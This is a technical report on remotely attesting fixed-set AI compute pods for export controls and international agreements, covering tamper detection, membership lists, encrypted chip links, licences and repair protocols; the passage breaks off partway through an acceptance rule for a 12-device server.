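# Remote attestation of fixed-set AI compute pods and detection of configuration tampering

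## What a fixed-set pod is and what has to be attested

A fixed-set pod is a predefined group of AI chips with fast links inside the group and tightly limited communication outside it. The owner can use it to run AI models and to train small or medium-sized ones, but cannot easily join many pods into a machine big enough for the largest training runs. The US government has considered loosening export restrictions on powerful chips if companies export them in such pods. Researchers have also proposed the pods for international agreements on AI, where each side would want to know that the other is keeping to a limit on training.

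Both uses fail if the owner can secretly rewire the pod, so a distant party needs a way to confirm that the pod still has its authorised chips, firmware, links and outside connections. Remote attestation, in which a device signs a report about its own state for someone elsewhere to check, can already confirm some of this for single devices. No company or government has published a complete system for pods.

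### Fixed sets and adjustable caps

Training a large model spreads the work over many chips, which must keep exchanging intermediate results. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) gives the example of a frontier developer using more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A pod is several hundred times smaller. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a hypothetical set of 128 chips whose outside connection can carry a running model's input and output text, but not gradients, the numerical corrections that chips share during training.

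Rough arithmetic shows why a slow connection hinders training but not text generation. A full set of gradients for a 70-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, comes to 140 gigabytes. A link of 1 gigabyte per second takes 140 seconds to carry it, and ordinary training repeats the exchange at each of many thousands of steps. At four bytes per token (a word or a piece of one), the same link carries 250 million tokens of text a second, far more than 128 chips could generate.

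The gap may not last, because newer training methods let groups of chips work alone for longer and exchange less data. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that fixed sets could rapidly lose their effect as these methods improve. This is a weakness of the policy, not the attestation, since a pod can be exactly as its maker built it and still take part in a large training run that needs little enough communication.

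The main alternative to a fixed set is an adjustable cap, which lets any authorised chips connect, up to a number that a trusted authority such as a regulator can change. In the design O'Gara and colleagues describe, each chip has a secure cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. Each chip also periodically checks the current cap and cuts off some of its connections if the authority has lowered the cap.

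A verifier checks attestation reports against what it expects. For a fixed set, that is a list written when the maker assembled the pod. For a cap, it is a number that may have changed recently, so the verifier also has to know that every chip received the change and that nobody forged it. An attacker could attack the channel that carries these changes and tell the chips that the cap is higher.

A pod that accepts only its original members cannot take a spare when a part fails. This is a problem in large clusters, where chips and network equipment fail often enough that operators must keep replacing them. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether there is a secure way to update the list of permitted chips.

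### Where the idea came from

The name "fixed set" comes from a RAND working paper of January 2024, but the idea appeared in a US export rule three months earlier. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, revised the restrictions on advanced chips. On the Bureau's control list, entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them. At the end of the rule, the Bureau asked the public whether a technical device could keep such chips from working together in large numbers, so that products fitted with it could be exempt from both entries.

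The Bureau suggested a product that might hold up to, for example, 256 AI accelerators along with their processors and network cards, all on fast links, and communicate with the outside at no more than 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Limiting one direction is enough to hamper ordinary distributed training, because every participant has to send and receive updates. Each device might present a cryptographic signature to the others, using keys held in a tamperproof component in the silicon. The Bureau asked for proposals that would be difficult to circumvent, and for estimates of cost, timing and demand.

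Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, responded to the same problem in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. Its subtitle is almost identical to the heading of the Bureau's question. Later writers, including Scher and Thiergart, cite it for the approach. Kulp is also a lead author of the 2025 report by O'Gara and colleagues, which came out of an August 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers.

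According to that report, the chips in a fixed-set pod should be authorised to connect only to each other. A hardware root of trust should protect the integrity of these connections, and the chips should test for unauthorised changes and stop working if they find any. The report lists as open research questions how to attest a pod's integrity remotely and what mechanisms could detect tampering with its configuration. The first question can't be answered well without answering the second, because a clean attestation is evidence of integrity only if an altered pod could not have produced it.

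### Attesting one chip

For single devices, attestation is an ordinary commercial technology. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, mentions that Google uses it to verify that chips in its data centres remain uncompromised, and that many multiplayer games rely on a related security device to stop cheating. Details vary between products, but a typical exchange goes like this:

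1. During manufacture, the chip's root of trust generates a pair of keys. The root of trust is the small hardware component that holds the device's secret key and whose correct behaviour everyone has to assume. The private key stays inside it. The manufacturer signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip of a certain model.
2. When the chip starts, the root of trust computes a cryptographic hash of the firmware before that firmware runs. A hash is a short number, often 256 or 384 bits long, that comes out completely different if even one bit of the input changes. The recorded hash is the measurement. The first piece of firmware then measures the next piece, and so on up. Many designs fold these into one running value, *M*new = *H*(*M*old ‖ *H*(component)), where *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings. The final value then depends on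 every component and on the order in which they loaded.
3. The verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number. Without it, an owner could save a good report from Monday, change the firmware on Tuesday and keep sending Monday's report.
4. The chip puts the measurements and the nonce into a report and signs the report with its private key.
5. The verifier follows the certificate chain. The chip's own certificate usually carries the signature of an intermediate authority, whose certificate in turn carries the signature of the manufacturer's root authority. The verifier already holds the root certificate. If each signature in the chain is valid, the verifier can trust the chip's public key and use it to check the signature on the report, and then that the nonce is the one it sent.
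6. Last, the verifier compares each measurement with its reference value, the measurement it would expect from an unaltered device.

If everything matches, the verifier knows that something holding a genuine chip's private key received this nonce and signed measurements matching the expected firmware. This is useful, but the measurements usually date from start-up, so they may not change if an attacker takes over the firmware while it is running. The report also doesn't show where the chip is. An owner could forward the verifier's challenge to a genuine chip in another building and send back its answer, which is known as a relay.

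Each chip's report also covers only that chip. *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (Sfyrakis and Gross, 2020) describes the traditional scheme as one in which a single node proves its own state to a remote verifier. A pod's verifier could ask each of 128 chips for a report, but would still have to combine the reports into one statement about the group.

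### Five things to establish about a pod

A verifier has to establish that a pod contains the right devices, that they run the right firmware, that the internal links are correct, that the pod has no more outside communication than the rules allow, and that nobody has opened the hardware. An owner can violate any one of these conditions without violating the others.

The verifier checks the pod's devices against the membership list, the signed record of which devices belong to the pod and which links are allowed. If the owner replaces one of 128 authorised chips with an unregistered chip, the substitute cannot sign with the missing chip's key, so the verifier receives 127 valid reports and one failure. If the owner instead keeps all 128 and adds a 129th, every report the verifier requests is valid, because it has no reason to challenge the extra chip. O'Gara and colleagues raise a version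 of this concern when they warn that developers may report their training activity selectively and leave some devices out.

Components can also be taken out of one product and built into another. In November 2023 the trade press reported on assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centres. To counter this kind of rebuilding, O'Gara and colleagues suggest component pairing, in which parts compare identifiers and do not work in a new combination.

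Firmware is the property that single-device attestation handles best. If an owner installs a modified version that skips the check of the membership list, the measurement no longer matches the reference value. Old official firmware is harder to handle because the manufacturer's signature on it is real. An owner could reinstall a version with a known flaw and exploit it. The verifier will detect this only if it has removed the old version from its reference values. CNAS proposes a hardened security module that would block a chip from operating unless its firmware is valid and up to date.

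The verifier also needs a topology check, which tests whether the pod's internal links connect the devices in the expected pattern. An owner could unplug the cables that join half of the chips to the other half and run them to a neighbouring pod. All 128 chips would still be genuine and produce the same firmware hashes, because a firmware hash does not depend on the cabling.

The devices themselves hold little information about that pattern. O'Gara and colleagues point out that network cards and switches receive information only about their direct neighbours, while a server's main processor can detect its own interfaces but may have no record of the cluster's overall layout. They also describe how data can bypass NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between GPUs, by leaving a chip through PCIe, the standard connection to the server's processor, and travelling from there to other AI chips. Training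 would be slower this way, though perhaps not slow enough to deter someone determined.

One response is to inspect the hardware in person, so that verification is not purely remote. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes physical security a precondition. Guards, access controls and inspections have to ensure correct wiring and installation, though inspectors would not need to examine the silicon in depth. Scher and Thiergart likewise expect bandwidth limits to require physical access and monitoring, but not access to the owner's code.

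The simplest way to violate the limit on outside communication is to add a network card. A 400-gigabit card can carry 50 gigabytes a second, fifty times the limit in the Bureau's example. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that a network cable's bandwidth restricts how much data can leave through it, even when the security software has failed, but this holds only for cables the verifier knows about. The verifier wants to establish that data has no other way out, and a signed report from one device inside the pod is weak evidence that a second device is absent.

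An attacker may need very few of these exits, because chips in a pod can first average their gradients among themselves and then send only a single copy to the next pod. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a small number of compromised devices could act as the bridge between pods, which would make cheating much easier than under a mechanism that forces the attacker to defeat every chip. A verifier with good evidence about 99 percent of a pod's components may therefore still miss a compromised device that connects it to another pod.

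All of these checks assume intact hardware. An owner who opens a chip's package and reads out the private key can load the key into another computer and use it to send passing reports indefinitely. Scher and Thiergart call protection of the private key the main security issue for chips that report their own location, since anyone who extracts the key can fake the location. The same is true of reports about firmware and links. O'Gara and colleagues say the tools for such attacks are getting cheaper, including scanning electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and focused ion beams, which can add or remove material on a finished chip.

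### When the owner is the adversary

Most chip security protects a chip's users from others, such as data thieves. Confidential computing extends this to rented machines, using hardware isolation and encryption to protect a workload from the machine's operator, and attestation to prove that the protection is active. For example, a hospital renting a cloud server can check, before uploading patient records, that the cloud company will not be able to read them.

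The cloud company has physical access to the server, but it also has a reputation and customers who would leave if they found out that its staff were taking chips apart. A pod's owner may have no such customers, since it may well be the pod's only user. The owner also profits from a false report and keeps the hardware in its own building for years. O'Gara and colleagues describe this as a new threat model, in which the users themselves could be the attackers. According to CNAS, commercial versions of on-chip security are typically not designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

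The change also affects which evidence is useful. Nvidia already sells management software that shows operators in detail how their cluster is put together, and this would be the easiest way for a cooperative owner to document a pod. But the software runs on machines the owner controls, and O'Gara and colleagues doubt that a regulator could rely on it for enforcement without leaving easy ways to cheat.

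Some owners are more dangerous than others, and the CNAS report by Aarne, Fist and Withers distinguishes three levels of adversary. In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and very much want to avoid discovery. An example might be a company with a large legitimate business that is tempted to bend a rule for convenience. In a covertly adversarial context, attackers will spend a great deal but still want to stay hidden, like a government that has signed an agreement and intends to cheat on it. In an openly adversarial context, attackers will spend very large sums and no longer care who finds out, as when a state has decided to leave the agreement and keep the chips.

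A detection system deters the first two adversaries by making them fear being caught. Against an open adversary, it can at best give early warning, and the owner can keep using the pod unless it stops working. Scher and Thiergart plan for sophisticated, well-resourced states. This seems the right assumption for a verification scheme between governments, and it sets a far higher standard than commercial products now have to meet.

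### Degrees of protection against tampering

Engineers use several terms for how hardware handles physical attack. Tamper-resistant hardware makes an attack too expensive for some attackers. Tamper-proof hardware would withstand every relevant attacker, so the term describes a goal more than any real device. Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that an attack has happened, but does not stop it. Tamper-responsive hardware (some authors write "tamper-respondent") acts when it detects tampering, for example by erasing its keys.

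These qualities suit different adversaries. CNAS considers tamper evidence a promising next step for AI chips and thinks it could be sufficient where occasional physical inspections are possible. On its own, it would do little for a verifier who never visits and so never sees the broken seal. It would also do little against an adversary willing to tamper openly. In early 2024 CNAS estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security with 18 months to four years of work, and identified tamper evidence and tamper-proofing as the main technical challenge.

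Tamper response comes closer to what a remote verifier needs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting one or more AI chips in a secure enclosure with an extra processor that can enforce rules on what the chips do. If sensors detect an attempt to open the enclosure, the system wipes its secrets, including the private key each chip uses to sign its claims. Designers could also make the system blow many microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently. Without the key, the chip cannot give a valid response to a fresh nonce, so even a break-in that nobody witnessed causes an attestation failure that the verifier can detect remotely.

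Chips can also fail to answer for innocent reasons. O'Gara and colleagues caution that even a low rate of false alarms could disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips. If each enclosure in a pod of 256 has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of triggering by mistake, the yearly chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999^256, or about 23 percent. An owner who has attacked a chip could blame a faulty sensor, and the verifier would have trouble disproving this without sending someone to inspect the chip.

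## Design proposals: how a pod would be locked and how it would report on itself

An engineer can lock a pod by limiting how much data its outside cables carry, or by encrypting its traffic so that only authorised chips can read it. Published designs use one or both methods and install the lock either at the factory or in a data centre that is already running.

### Locking the cables and locking the data

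Kulp and colleagues proposed the fixed set. O'Gara and colleagues describe how the manufacturer would set it at the factory, by authorising each chip to connect only with the others in its pod. The rule is complete when the pod ships, so the owner doesn't need anyone's permission to switch the pod on.

Scher and Thiergart adapt the idea to chips already in use, which would need no new features. They would put special network equipment between pods, with a physical switch that has a fast position (for example, 400 gigabits per second) and a slow one (1 megabit per second). Inspectors and security cameras would check the switch's position.

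Scher and Thiergart chose 1 megabit per second by working out what training and text generation each require. Their example is Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, on pods of 128 H100 chips. In ordinary training, each pod has to send and receive a full set of gradients, about 812 gigabytes, every 6.2 seconds. They assume that better training methods let pods exchange updates 100 times less often and compress each update 100-fold.

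| Traffic or limit | Rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, full gradients | 131 GB/s each way |
| The Bureau of Industry and Security's example limit (2023) | 1 GB/s in at least one direction |
| Training with 10,000 times less communication | 13.1 MB/s each way |
| Scher and Thiergart's suggested limit | 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s) each way |
| Text entering the pod when it runs the model | 85 KB/s |

The Bureau's example limit would slow ordinary training of this model about 131-fold, but it is 76 times what the improved methods would need. The two 100-fold savings are rough, and they determine how soon this matters. The evidence for less frequent updates comes from models with about a billion parameters or fewer, and the evidence for compression comes from fine-tuning, which adjusts an already trained model.

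Under the tighter limit, loading Llama 3.1 into the pod would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore allow the fast position perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 gigabits per second, loading takes 16 seconds. An owner could use the same 16 seconds to send a full set of gradients, but the improved training methods in their example need an exchange about every ten minutes. Short openings therefore add little risk if the verifier has a record of each one.

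With encryption, an unauthorised chip on the same cable receives nothing it can use. This approach comes from work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG). The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) required that nobody be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device, even by sophisticated physical tampering, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without new hardware. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) added that the mechanism should be fully open source, so that all parties to an agreement could audit it.

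In *Part II*, the technical volume of a three-part report on flexHEG, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe a small "guarantee processor" on or near each AI chip. It collects measurements, checks them against the rules and signs certificates with the result. In the version they consider most robust, the processor sits on the path data takes in and out of the chip, a position they call an interlock. It controls the keys that encrypt this data, so it has a direct record of which chips exchange data, and its designers don't have to understand or trust the inner workings of the AI chip.

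Encryption at these speeds takes a lot of computation. Petrie and Aarne estimate that AES-GCM, a standard method that both hides data and reveals changes to it, takes about 75 operations per byte. An H100 moves up to 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, so encrypting all of it would take the equivalent of about 3 percent of the chip's computing power. Encrypting the slower PCIe connection would take about 0.5 percent. In practice, dedicated circuits would do this work, and these percentages give a rough idea of their size and energy use.

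### From the factory to a shutdown

A pod could combine the fixed set with the flexHEG method of exchanging keys. O'Gara and colleagues leave many of the factory steps open, so the details of enrolment and of the membership list below are one plausible way to fill them in. For a pod of 72 chips:

1. Each chip generates its own key pair from random numbers produced on the chip, so factory staff have no copy of the private key to leak.
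2. The factory enrols the chip by certifying its public key and entering its identity in a registry. If the guarantee processor is a separate part, workers attach it during assembly. Petrie and Aarne warn that someone could divert a fraction of the chips before this happens, which would be harder if the processor were on the same piece of silicon.
3. An issuer signs the membership list. The list holds a version number, the 72 identities and public keys, the permitted links, the limit on outside traffic and the oldest firmware allowed. Each chip stores the issuer's public key in memory that the owner can't rewrite. The issuer could be one regulator or a group. Petrie and Aarne describe a rule under which devices accept an update only if *k* of *n* named parties have signed it, so that no single government can change the rules alone.
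4. At start-up, each chip measures its firmware, checks the signature on the list and confirms that its own identity is there. It then sends a nonce to the other members and checks that each reply carries a signature from a listed key. If every chip checks every other, there are 2,556 pairs.
5. The chips exchange session keys, the temporary keys that encrypt their traffic. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol, each guarantee processor generates a random key for its own outgoing data, encrypts a copy for each permitted recipient using that recipient's public key, and sends the copies out. The recipients load the key into the hardware that decrypts incoming data. An unlisted chip gets no copy.
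6. The outside ports open at the permitted speed. Petrie and Aarne also suggest holding incoming data in a buffer, since a delay of even a few seconds could seriously slow an attempt to train one model across several clusters. The delay would also affect anyone using the pod to run a chatbot.
7. At regular intervals, the verifier sends fresh nonces. Each chip returns a signed report with its firmware measurements, its version of the list, the neighbours it has authenticated and the amount of data that has passed through its outside ports. Combining 72 of these reports into one verdict requires a formal rule of its own.
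8. If a check fails, the pod restricts itself. A chip that presents an unlisted key gets no session keys. A chip with the wrong firmware doesn't start. If sensors find that someone has opened an enclosure, the chip erases its keys or permanently disables itself.

In the fifth step, the guarantee processors can look up public keys in a local table or request them from an outside authority, which may refuse. A table frozen at the factory creates a fixed set, while an outside authority creates something close to an adjustable cap. The same hardware could support either policy, so a government wouldn't have to choose between them before the chips went into production.

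Periodic reports do not restrain an owner who stops sending them. To deal with this, both O'Gara and colleagues and Petrie and Aarne describe operating licences, signed messages without which a chip slows down or stops. A pod's issuer could renew the licence only after receiving good reports. The owner can deliver the licence to the pod by any channel, so the pod doesn't need an internet connection. A rogue pod can keep running until its licence expires, so an owner who rewires it the day after renewing a three-month licence has almost three months of use. Shorter licences reduce this time but give the owner more work and create more chances for a late message to stop a legitimate business.

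### Where to put the check

A designer could place the rule in any of five parts of a cluster.

| Place | What it can observe of the topology | How an owner could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Management software | The whole cluster, as the devices describe it | Edit the software or the data it receives |
| Host processor | Its own PCIe devices and network interfaces | Run different software |
| Network card | Its direct neighbour and the traffic leaving the server | Replace the card or add another |
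| Switch | The devices on its own ports | Run cables around it or replace it |
| AI chip | Its own links and the identity at the far end of each | Defeat the signed firmware or attack the silicon |

Management software can monitor the most but is the least protected. For Nvidia equipment, O'Gara and colleagues list NCCL, a library that training programs use to exchange data between GPUs, UFM, which manages networks, and DCGM, which manages clusters. Because data centres use different layouts and suppliers, a regulator would need a version of the rule for each combination.

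A trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose contents the processor can attest, can partly protect software on the host processor. This makes it harder to falsify a record of what ran. But as Petrie and Aarne point out, it doesn't stop the owner from running other software without checks.

They consider the network card the most promising component for outside developers to modify. Modern cards already contain general-purpose processors and encryption hardware, and some handle 800 gigabits per second. Amazon uses its own cards as a security boundary in its Nitro system and also fits them in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. In a fixed-set pod, though, most internal traffic goes over NVLink and never reaches the card. The card could enforce the limit on outside traffic, but it wouldn't detect a 73rd chip on the NVLink network. The cards are also easy to swap, as Amazon does, so a dishonest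 owner could replace the modified card with an ordinary one.

Component pairing could prevent that swap by making the AI chip work only with the card or guarantee processor that the factory matched to it. One way is to give both parts a certificate and have each check the other's. Another method needs no stored secret. All About Circuits, an electronics publication, describes two chips that manufacturers make side by side on the same wafer so that they share the same random physical variations. After cutting, each chip can use this shared fingerprint to recognise the other without contacting a server. This would suit parts that are never separated, such as a GPU and a guarantee processor on the same board. It would be a poor fit for the 72 members of a pod, because a replacement chip would not match any chip already there.

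Switches in a rack like Nvidia's carry traffic between many chips, so a few of them can observe much of the internal network. Some switches also speed up training by adding up gradients as they pass through, but they can't do this if the gradients are encrypted and they lack the keys. Petrie and Aarne propose making each switch a full member of the pod, with its own guarantee processor and keys. This preserves the speed but gives an attacker another kind of device to target.

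The AI chip is the hardest part to alter. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processor cores, some of which manage the whole GPU and can reach everything in it. New firmware for these cores might add the membership check without new silicon, but neither the owner nor a regulator can install it without the manufacturer's signature. An attacker with the right equipment can sometimes bypass the signature check by disturbing the chip's voltage while it runs. The membership check also has to cover the detour through PCIe, which O'Gara and colleagues suggest making less attractive by adding delay.

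The AI chip should enforce the membership rule, and the network card should limit outside traffic. An owner who wants to add an extra chip and also give the pod a fast outside connection would then have to defeat two components, possibly from two manufacturers, and the verifier could compare their reports.

Much of this could rest on features that chips already have, including device keys, signed firmware and rollback protection, which stops a chip from installing firmware older than a version number in its secure memory. The H100 also has hardware for encrypting PCIe traffic, but not NVLink traffic. By April 2025, Nvidia had suggested that its next generation, Blackwell, might be able to encrypt both.

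If the fast links are not encrypted, chips could instead challenge one another at random moments. O'Gara and colleagues expect this to be less secure. A genuine chip could answer each challenge while an unauthorised one used the link between challenges. Petrie and Aarne propose authenticating a random sample of the traffic itself, which leaves fewer gaps and has a small fraction of the overhead of full encryption.

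Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding flexHEG circuits to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. They estimate another 2.7 to 3.9 years for these chips to displace older ones in frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. A firmware version could arrive much sooner and would cover chips that owners already have, but it would be only as secure as those chips are now.

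### Replacing a failed chip

A pod that could never accept a new part would be simpler to verify, but it would wear out. Meta reported in 2024 that during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips, faulty GPUs interrupted the run 148 times and faults in the GPUs' memory interrupted it another 72 times. That is about 9 interruptions per 100 chips per year. If each one had required a new chip, a 72-chip pod would need 6.5 replacements a year, or one about every eight weeks.

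This is probably too high, since some chips recover after a restart. If a third of the interruptions required a new part, the pod would need about two a year. Even at a failure rate of 1 percent per chip per year, the pod would have a 97 percent chance of losing at least one chip within five years.

Petrie and Aarne would prefer not to reopen a secure enclosure, so they suggest building in spare chips. Suppose a manufacturer puts 80 chips in a sealed pod that needs 72. At a failure rate of 1 percent a year, the pod would lose about four chips over five years and keep working. At 3 percent, it would lose about eleven and fall short. The verifier should count all 80 from the start, because working spares add computing power.

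A pod that allows repairs needs a way to change the membership list without letting the owner change it at will. The design for licences that O'Gara and colleagues describe contains a useful part. Each new licence has a higher number than the last, and the chip rejects any number lower than the most recent one it has used. The same method can protect the list. If the pod is on version 17, a repair might go like this:

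1. The owner reports the failure, and the other members sign a statement that the chip has stopped responding.
2. The issuer approves a repair and names a specific replacement, which the factory has already enrolled with its own key and certificate.
3. A technician swaps the parts under a camera or in front of an inspector and puts the old chip in a sealed container.
4. The issuer signs version 18 of the list. It contains the new chip's identity, omits the old one and includes a hash of version 17, so that the versions form a chain.
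5. Each member checks the signature, the hash and the number. It then raises a counter in its secure memory to 18. The counter can only go up, so the member will reject version 17 from now on, even though the issuer's signature on it is still genuine.
6. The pod restarts and all members generate new session keys. The old chip gets none of them.
7. The verifier requests a fresh report from all 72 members. If every report shows version 18, the verifier closes the repair and stops accepting reports that show version 17.
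8. The old chip goes back to the manufacturer, which destroys it or erases its key. The registry marks its identity as retired.

The counter works only in chips that have received the new list. An owner could pretend that a chip has failed, obtain the replacement and then disconnect 35 members before the update arrives. These 35 and the "failed" chip would still hold version 17 and accept one another, forming a working group of 36 chips. The verifier would notice 35 missing reports but couldn't switch the group off. Operating licences solve this. Petrie and Aarne propose that each licence specify the lowest version of the rules it permits, and the issuer could do the same for the membership list. Chips stuck on version 17 would then stop when their current licence ended.

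To tell a repair from tampering, a verifier can first check the order of events. In a repair, the issuer gives approval before the hardware changes, and the new identity is one the issuer chose. In tampering, a chip stops responding or an unknown key appears, and the explanation comes later. The order of events isn't conclusive, because chips can fail without warning and a failed chip can't sign a report on the cause. The verifier therefore needs the part itself, so that an examiner can look for cut packaging, drilled holes or signs of probing, and check whether the chip is faulty.

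Getting the old part back also matters because an owner who reports a false failure and keeps the chip gains a working chip outside the pod. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a central database that records each chip's serial number, owners and transfers, and the return should be logged there as a transfer. If the returned chip's key signs another report, the verifier knows that someone has put the chip back into use.

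Statistics could help a verifier detect false failure claims by owners of many pods. At Meta's rate, a pod with 15 failures in a year would be suspicious, because chance alone would produce that many in only about 0.3 percent of pods. One false claim per pod per year would not stand out in any single pod, but across 1,000 pods it would raise the total from about 6,500 to 7,500, when chance would typically shift the total by only about 80. The comparison depends on knowing the honest failure rate, which can differ between chip generations and cooling systems, so the verifier would want figures from owners with no reason to cheat.

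### One compromised member

Suppose an owner gains control of one chip through a flaw in its firmware. The chip is still on the membership list, so the other members send it session keys and gradients as usual. It decrypts the gradients and passes the averaged result out through a port whose limit it no longer enforces. If the owner does the same in a second pod, the two pods can train one model together. Traffic inside each pod looks normal, because every member receives averaged gradients during ordinary training.

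The bridge doesn't need to be fast. Scher and Thiergart's figure for improved training methods is 13.1 megabytes per second, or 105 megabits per second. They note that a 5G phone can reach around 500 megabits per second, so they suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal shield that blocks radio signals.

To join pods into a larger cluster, an owner would usually have to compromise at least one chip in each pod, because the uncompromised chips don't accept high-speed data from outside their pod. A cluster of 100,000 chips would consist of about 1,389 pods of 72, so the owner would have to compromise about 1,389 chips. If the mechanism had to be defeated on every chip, the number would be 100,000. At $10,000 per chip, a physical attack would cost about $14 million in the first case and $1 billion in the second. The $10,000 figure is only an illustration, and Petrie and Aarne say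 the real cost per device is hard to estimate. A firmware flaw that an owner can exploit remotely would cost almost nothing to repeat. If the limit on outside traffic is in a switch that several pods share, compromising that switch could be enough to join them all.

Encryption can make a compromised chip more damaging. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol, each chip uses a single session key for everything it sends, because AI programs often send the same data to many chips at once. In a pod where all 72 chips communicate directly, each chip therefore holds the keys of the other 71. A compromised chip could give these keys to unregistered chips on the same network, which could then read the pod's traffic and send messages that appear to come from chips in the pod. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip occasionally use its private key to sign a hash of what it has sent. This would expose forged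 messages but wouldn't stop the eavesdropping. Using a separate key for each pair of chips would limit the damage, but a chip would have to encrypt the same data up to 71 times.

A separate, well-protected network card is a better defence against the bridge, since a compromised AI chip can't raise a limit that another device enforces. The owner would need another route out, such as an unused NVLink port, a second card or a hidden radio. These are physical additions, so cameras and inspections might find them.

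*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends using fixed sets only alongside mechanisms that track or limit total computation over time. Licences could do this if each one allowed a chip to perform a certain number of operations. Joining pods would not increase that allowance, so it would no longer be a cheap way around the rules. To train beyond the allowance, the owner would have to defeat the meter in every chip.

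## Protocol analysis: from many signed device reports to one statement about the pod

Each report covers only the chip that signed it, so a verifier that receives valid reports from eight genuine GPUs can't tell whether they are in one server or in eight different buildings.

Commercial services already collect reports in batches. Intel (2026) documents a service in which one request can cover up to eight Nvidia GPUs and the reply includes an overall pass or fail. Intel's sample reply also gives each GPU's model, identity number, firmware and driver versions, and the results of several certificate checks. It doesn't list links or neighbours, so an overall pass means only that every GPU passed individually. To verify a pod, the verifier also needs each device to report what it is connected to, and a rule for combining the reports.

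### What the standards provide

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* as RFC 9334 in January 2023. The document defines a composite device as one whose trustworthiness can be determined only by checking all of its parts. Its example is a large router with several slots, each of which produces evidence about itself. The main slot, or "lead attester", collects this evidence, adds its own evidence about the layout of the whole router, and sends everything to the verifier.

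In a pod, the lead attester would probably be the server's main processor, whose software the owner controls. *Taxonomy of Composite Attesters*, an IETF working draft by Richardson, Birkholz and colleagues (2026), notes a related problem. The main processor could read a component's memory directly on older computer buses, but on PCIe and other modern connections the data passes through the component's own firmware, which can return false data. Each device in a pod should therefore sign its own report, and the main processor should only relay the messages.

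Richardson and colleagues distinguish a verifier that examines each component ("Verifier le petit") from one that examines how the components are arranged ("Verifier le grand"). They compare the second task to inspecting a car, where three sound wheels are not enough and a fifth may be acceptable if it is in the spare-wheel holder. Their draft doesn't yet explain how to check the arrangement. Some of its diagrams mark the binding between components as unspecified, and its security section is a placeholder.

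SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model, lets hardware components check one another. It is developed by the standards body DMTF, and *Formal Analysis of SPDM* (Cremers, Dax and Naska) lists AMD, Google, Huawei, Intel and Nvidia among the companies behind DMTF. Firmware Security's *DMTF releases SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) 0.95 spec* (2019) quotes a description of SPDM as covering authentication, firmware measurement and certificate retrieval. One device requests another's certificates, sends it a nonce and checks the returned signature. It can then request signed measurements or set up an encrypted session. Each exchange has two parties, so SPDM can establish that a GPU and a switch are neighbours, but something else has to combine 32 such results into one statement about the pod.

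DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, ties a chip's keys to its firmware. The Trusted Computing Group, another industry body, publishes the standard. Each chip has a unique secret, *s*₀, that it can read only at the very start of booting. The hardware combines this secret with a hash of the first firmware layer and then locks *s*₀ away until the next restart. Each layer does the same for the next:

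*s*₁ = *F*(*s*₀, *H*(layer 1)), *s*₂ = *F*(*s*₁, *H*(layer 2)), and so on.

*F* is a one-way function, so nobody can compute *s*₁ from *s*₂. Each layer derives a signing key from its own secret and certifies the next layer's key. If an owner modifies layer 2, the chip computes a different *s*₂ and can no longer sign with the old layer-2 key. If the membership list contained layer-2 keys, every update to layer 2 would change the identity of every chip, so it is better to list the layer-1 keys, which change rarely, and use them to certify the rest.

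Platform certificates, also from the Trusted Computing Group, come closest to a membership list. A manufacturer signs an inventory of a machine's components, with makers, models and serial numbers, and can issue further certificates when parts change. But something has to compare the inventory with the machine, and if that is a program on the owner's processor, the owner can alter it. The inventory also doesn't establish how the parts are cabled together.

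These standards are already in use at rack scale. NVIDIA's glossary for its rack systems includes SPDM, DICE and CoRIM (a standard format for reference values). A pod protocol could reuse them for individual devices and add a rule for the group.

### An acceptance rule for 12 devices

Consider a server with 8 GPUs and 4 switches, in which every GPU connects to every switch. It has 12 devices and 32 GPU-switch pairs. The membership list, *L*, contains each device's public key, its acceptable measurements and the 32 permitted links. One protocol that would check this pod works as follows:

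1. The verifier generates a nonce, *N*, sends it to all 12 devices and sets a deadline of a few seconds.
2. Each device authenticates the neighbour on each of its ports again, using a challenge that includes *N*.
3. Device *i* assembles a report, *R*ᵢ = (*i*, *N*, *H*(*L*), *M*ᵢ, *P*ᵢ). *H*(*L*) is the hash of the membership list, *M*ᵢ is the device's measurements, and *P*ᵢ lists its ports with the identity it authenticated on each one.
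4. The device signs the report with its private key. The server's main processor forwards the reports but can't change them without invalidating the signatures.

The verifier accepts the pod only if all of these conditions hold:

- Every member has sent a report before the deadline, with a valid signature, the correct nonce and the correct hash of *L*.
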